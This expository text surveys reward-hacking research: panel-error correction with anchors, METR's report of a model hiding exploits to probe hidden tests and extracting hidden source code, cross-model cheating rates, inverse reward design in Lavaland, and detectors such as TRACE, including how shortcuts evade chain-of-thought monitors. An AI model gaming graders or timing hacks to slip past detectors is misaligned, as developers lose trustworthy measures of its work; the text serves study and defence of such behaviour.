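Afrin and Shihab make the requirement of independence precise using an outside measure of quality, which they call an anchor. Subtracting the anchor's score from the panel's average gives an estimate of the panel's error, but this estimate also includes any noise in the anchor, which looks like an error that all the judges share. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, anchors with noise variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gave estimates of 0.87, 1.12 and 1.63.

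Their correction uses two anchors. Let $z$ be the panel's error, with prompt-wide offsets removed, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the errors of the anchors. The product of the two estimates is

$$(z-\eta_1)(z-\eta_2) = z^2 - z\eta_1 - z\eta_2 + \eta_1\eta_2$$

If the anchors' errors average zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with the panel's error, the last three terms average zero, leaving the average of $z^2$, which is the variance of the panel's error. In the simulation, the corrected estimates were 0.62 at every noise level.

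The correction fails badly when the anchors share the panel's error. In the earlier example of five judges, the common part of their errors, with a variance of 0.8, might be a liking for long answers. If both anchors overrate long answers by the same amounts, this part cancels in each subtraction, and the estimate is only 0.04 when the true variance is 0.84.

For this reason Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate reward model. Two reward models from different families don't necessarily qualify. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, two such models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they cannot both have been good measures of quality on the open-ended prompts.

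The correction also needs a lot of data to guarantee anything. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify an upper limit on the error of panels on GSM8K from 80 pairs of answers, using exact answers as one anchor and a reward model as the other. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so every certified limit equalled the largest error possible on the scoring scale. They calculate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs. On a task with an exact checker, a developer could instead use the checker as the reward.

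## Rewards written as rules or code

An exact checker, such as a test suite, gives the same result every time it runs on the same program, so an ensemble of ten copies would show zero disagreement. Dropout and distance from the training data can't estimate its uncertainty either, because a test suite has no units to switch off at random and no training data. Whether the checker rewards what its author wanted remains uncertain.

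Suppose a developer asks for a sorting function and tests it on three lists. A program that only looks up stored answers for those three lists passes, just as a real sorting function does. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) separates a task's intent, written as a sentence, from the reward that the code computes. It counts an output as a hack if the coded reward is higher than the true reward. The lookup program gets 1 from the tests but deserves 0. As with an error shared by a whole panel, the difference can't be seen from the scores alone.

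### What counts as a success

Current models exploit coded graders. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up.

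METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person needs. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
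| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The interval of 5 to 40 hours shows only how much the estimate might vary once METR has decided what counts as a success. That decision changes the estimate by a factor of about 24.

In other measurements, reward hacking rates differ widely between models and between tests of the same model. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's tests but 11 per cent on CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The 11 per cent was the lowest rate on CheatBench, where Grok reached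 78 per cent.

Developers can repair each faulty grader they find, but UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that doing so probably leaves the hacks that are harder to catch. They can instead assume from the start that the written reward is incomplete and work out which parts of it to trust.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. The paper assumes that the designer chose the reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind, so the reward is informative only about situations that occur in those environments.

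Let $w$ be the weights of the true reward and $\tilde w$ the weights the designer wrote down. Let $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ be the average features of the trajectories that a robot would follow in the training environment if it optimised $\tilde w$. The chance that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(\tilde w)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{w'} e^{\,\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi(w')}$$

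where the sum covers every reward she could have written, and becomes an integral if the weights are continuous. A higher $\beta$ means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each possible true reward given the written one:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w)$$

In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it. Invented numbers can illustrate the inference. Every cell on a route subtracts 1 point, grass subtracts 2 more, and lava carries no extra penalty. On the training map, a route over 5 cells of grass scores −15 and one over 8 cells of dirt scores −8, so the robot takes the dirt route.

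Suppose the true extra reward is −2 or 0 for grass, and −20, 0 or +20 for lava. All six combinations are equally likely beforehand, and the designer could have written any of them. The robot goes over dirt under the three with a grass penalty and over grass under the other three. With $\beta = 1$, the posterior is as follows.

| | Lava −20 | Lava 0 | Lava +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −2 | 31.8% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
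| Grass 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The robot now assigns a probability of about 95 per cent to the designer disliking grass, because whether the designer dislikes grass changes the best route on the training map. It has learned nothing about lava, even though the written reward gives lava a value of zero. A higher $\beta$ would raise the probability for grass but leave the three lava columns equal.

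The robot then gets a new map with a short route of 4 cells, one of them lava, and a detour of 7 dirt cells.

| Route | Written reward | Average over the posterior | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through lava | −4 | −4 | −24 |
| Detour | −7 | −7 | −7 |

Averaging doesn't help here, because the possible penalty and the possible bonus cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw samples from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst-case reward, which is the detour. If lava were worth +20, the robot would earn 23 fewer points by taking the detour. They acknowledge that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

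The same inference covers a simple form of reward hacking. Suppose the robot has two terrain sensors that always agree during training, but on a new map one sensor reads some cells as the target and the other reads them as grass. A reward based on either sensor would have produced the same training behaviour, so the posterior cannot favour one of them, and the cautious robot heads for a cell that both identify as the target. Similarly, passing the tests and solving the task go together in the programs that a test author imagines, but a program that looks up the answers passes the tests without solving the task.

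### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in gridworlds they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. When each terrain had its own feature, a robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The method also reduced reward hacking in the version with two sensors.

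In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, with no feature for lava. One reward was a linear function of these numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. With inverse reward design, the robot still avoided most of the danger, because many other linear functions fitted the training behaviour equally well and gave lava a low value.

The other way was to classify each cell as dirt, grass or target and reward the class. Both the literal robot and the cautious one did worse with this method. When a map had many lava cells, the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one for a target. The inference also used the classes instead of the original numbers, which made it harder to recognise lava as something new.

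### The worst case along a trajectory

There are two ways to be pessimistic about a trajectory. The planner can find the one sampled reward function that gives the lowest total, or it can pick the lowest reward separately at each step and add these up:

$$\min_{w} \sum_t w^\top\phi(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t \min_{w} w^\top\phi(s_t)$$

Taking the worst case at each step and then summing was substantially more robust in the experiments than summing before taking the worst case. The opposite seemed likely, because the step-by-step total is never higher than the other and may combine penalties that no single reward function contains. Summing first was also the better choice for standard deviations.

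Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that their approximate sampling is responsible. If ten unfamiliar terrains each have three equally likely and independent possible values, only one reward function in 59,049 gives all ten the lowest value, so a sample of 1,000 will probably not include it. The step-by-step version only needs each terrain to have a low value in at least one sample, which can be a different sample for each terrain.

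Worst-case planning also needs a common reference point, because adding a constant to all of one function's rewards can change which trajectory has the best worst case. The researchers compared three. If the starting state's reward is set to zero, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If the reference is the average features from training, it tries to repeat familiar behaviour. The third method compares each trajectory with all the others available under the same reward function. The training average worked best, which the researchers attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

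### Limits and later versions

The true reward has to be among those the method considers, as with pessimistic learning from comparisons. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no linear function of those values would match the designer's wishes. The model also treats the designer's errors as random, although real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

The other obstacle is computation, because calculating $Z(w)$ exactly means solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of alternatives or use a shortcut. In the shortcut, they find the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, treat it as $\beta$ demonstrations by an expert, and infer a reward from those. For a language model, each alternative test suite could require its own training run. Someone would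 also have to specify which programs the test author had in mind.

Several later methods gather more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment and combines these as independent observations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also infer a distribution over true rewards. The 2023 method starts from a set of possible rewards and doesn't need a first guess from the designer. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes 2021 work by He and Dragan in which the learner looks for an unusual environment where the written reward fails, so that the designer can revise it. This would resolve the question about lava without assuming that lava is bad.

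*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the true reward as a random variable that the agent doesn't know, and the written reward as an approximation of it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists inverse reward design among earlier methods that address reward hacking through the reward itself. Neither paper gives a practical way to compute a posterior over the intentions behind a large test suite.

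### Cutting the reasoning short

One can also look for exploitation without modelling what the reward's author intended. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that using a loophole is often easier than solving the task. Its method, TRACE, cuts off a model's written reasoning at successive points, makes the model answer immediately, and runs the grader on the answer. In mathematics, TRACE samples five answers at each point and averages their rewards. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used.

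Here are two invented solutions that both earn the full reward in the end.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Shortcut | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

TRACE raises an alarm if the area exceeds the average for the policy before training. It therefore needs no labelled examples of hacking and no estimate of reward uncertainty.

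Wang and colleagues trained models on tasks with planted loopholes. In the math tasks, either the correct answer appeared at the start of the prompt, disguised as a problem number, or the grader accepted any negative number. In the programming tasks, either the prompt contained the solution with an instruction not to use it, or the grader accepted any code containing the word "else". A response counted as a hack if it earned the reward only because of the loophole.

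TRACE achieved higher F1 scores than a larger language model that monitored the reasoning for cheating. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of hacks found. For a 3-billion-parameter policy given leaked answers in mathematics, TRACE's score came close to 1.0, while the monitor's levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE stayed at about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. When only part of the mathematics training data had a loophole, TRACE still rose above 0.8.

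The hack with negative numbers shows why the monitor struggled. The policy solved the problem in the usual way and added a minus sign to the final answer, so the reasoning looked normal. When forced to answer early, the policy also gave negative answers, which revealed the hack. KL divergence did not reveal the hacking, because it increased similarly in honest and hacking runs.

Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to search for an unknown loophole. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. It identified the disguised answers. However, they had told the model in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning, so this was an easier test than finding a loophole from scratch. The same search failed when they grouped responses by the monitor's verdicts instead, which suggests that the TRACE scores contributed.

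*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) tested TRACE in a similar set-up. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 and was lowest in programming when the prompt openly attributed the answer to a Stanford professor. The paper's own method, ConfLens, measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on particular answers at each point in the reasoning. It captures uncertainty about the answer, not the reward, and needs no grader. ConfLens did better than TRACE in four of the six settings and took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds instead of nearly 4.

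*Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses no grader. It forces the model to answer partway through its reasoning and checks when those answers begin to match its final answer. On 50 school mathematics problems, the median match began after 73 per cent of the reasoning without a hint and after 3 per cent with one, for an AUC of 0.878. But the model solved 40 of the problems without the hint, and the prompts used to force answers still contained it. An early match therefore shows that the answer was available but does not show that the model needed the hint.

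### Exploits that take as long as the task

TRACE depends on the shortcut being quick. An agent that spends most of a long run searching for hidden source code, as in one of METR's examples, can't give the expected answer until it finds the code. Its curve would rise late, like an honest agent's. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced a leaked answer such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. Policies took longer to learn to use these hints, but they had to write out the calculation, so the monitor could catch them. Reading the reasoning may therefore catch some of the cases that TRACE misses.

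EleutherAI found that accidental exploits are common early in training. These are harder to detect by measuring effort, because they take about as much effort as a correct solution, and harder to detect with a monitor, because the model doesn't intend to cheat.

The method can also raise a false alarm when a model knows the answer to an easy question immediately, or guesses it from a short list of options, but still writes out a long solution. In one experiment the policy stopped writing any reasoning, so there was nothing to cut. If the starting policy already uses a loophole, the alarm threshold is too high. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach a policy to delay the hack until the end of its reasoning, but they did not test this.

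Detectors that examine the whole run can catch slow exploits as well as quick ones, but only if they recognise them as exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) collected 517 programming runs covering 54 kinds of hack. GPT-5.2 detected 45 per cent of hacks when given each run alone and 63 per cent when given several to compare. Hacks that depended on the meaning of the task were harder to detect than those visible in the code's form.

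*hacktrace* (2026) instead trains a detector on labelled examples and reports an AUC of 0.998 for distinguishing hacks from other attempts at the same problem. A simple model using 22 fixed features reached 0.985 on the same data, so most of these hacks were easy to recognise. These scores give little indication of how well either detector would find a kind of hack that nobody has labelled.
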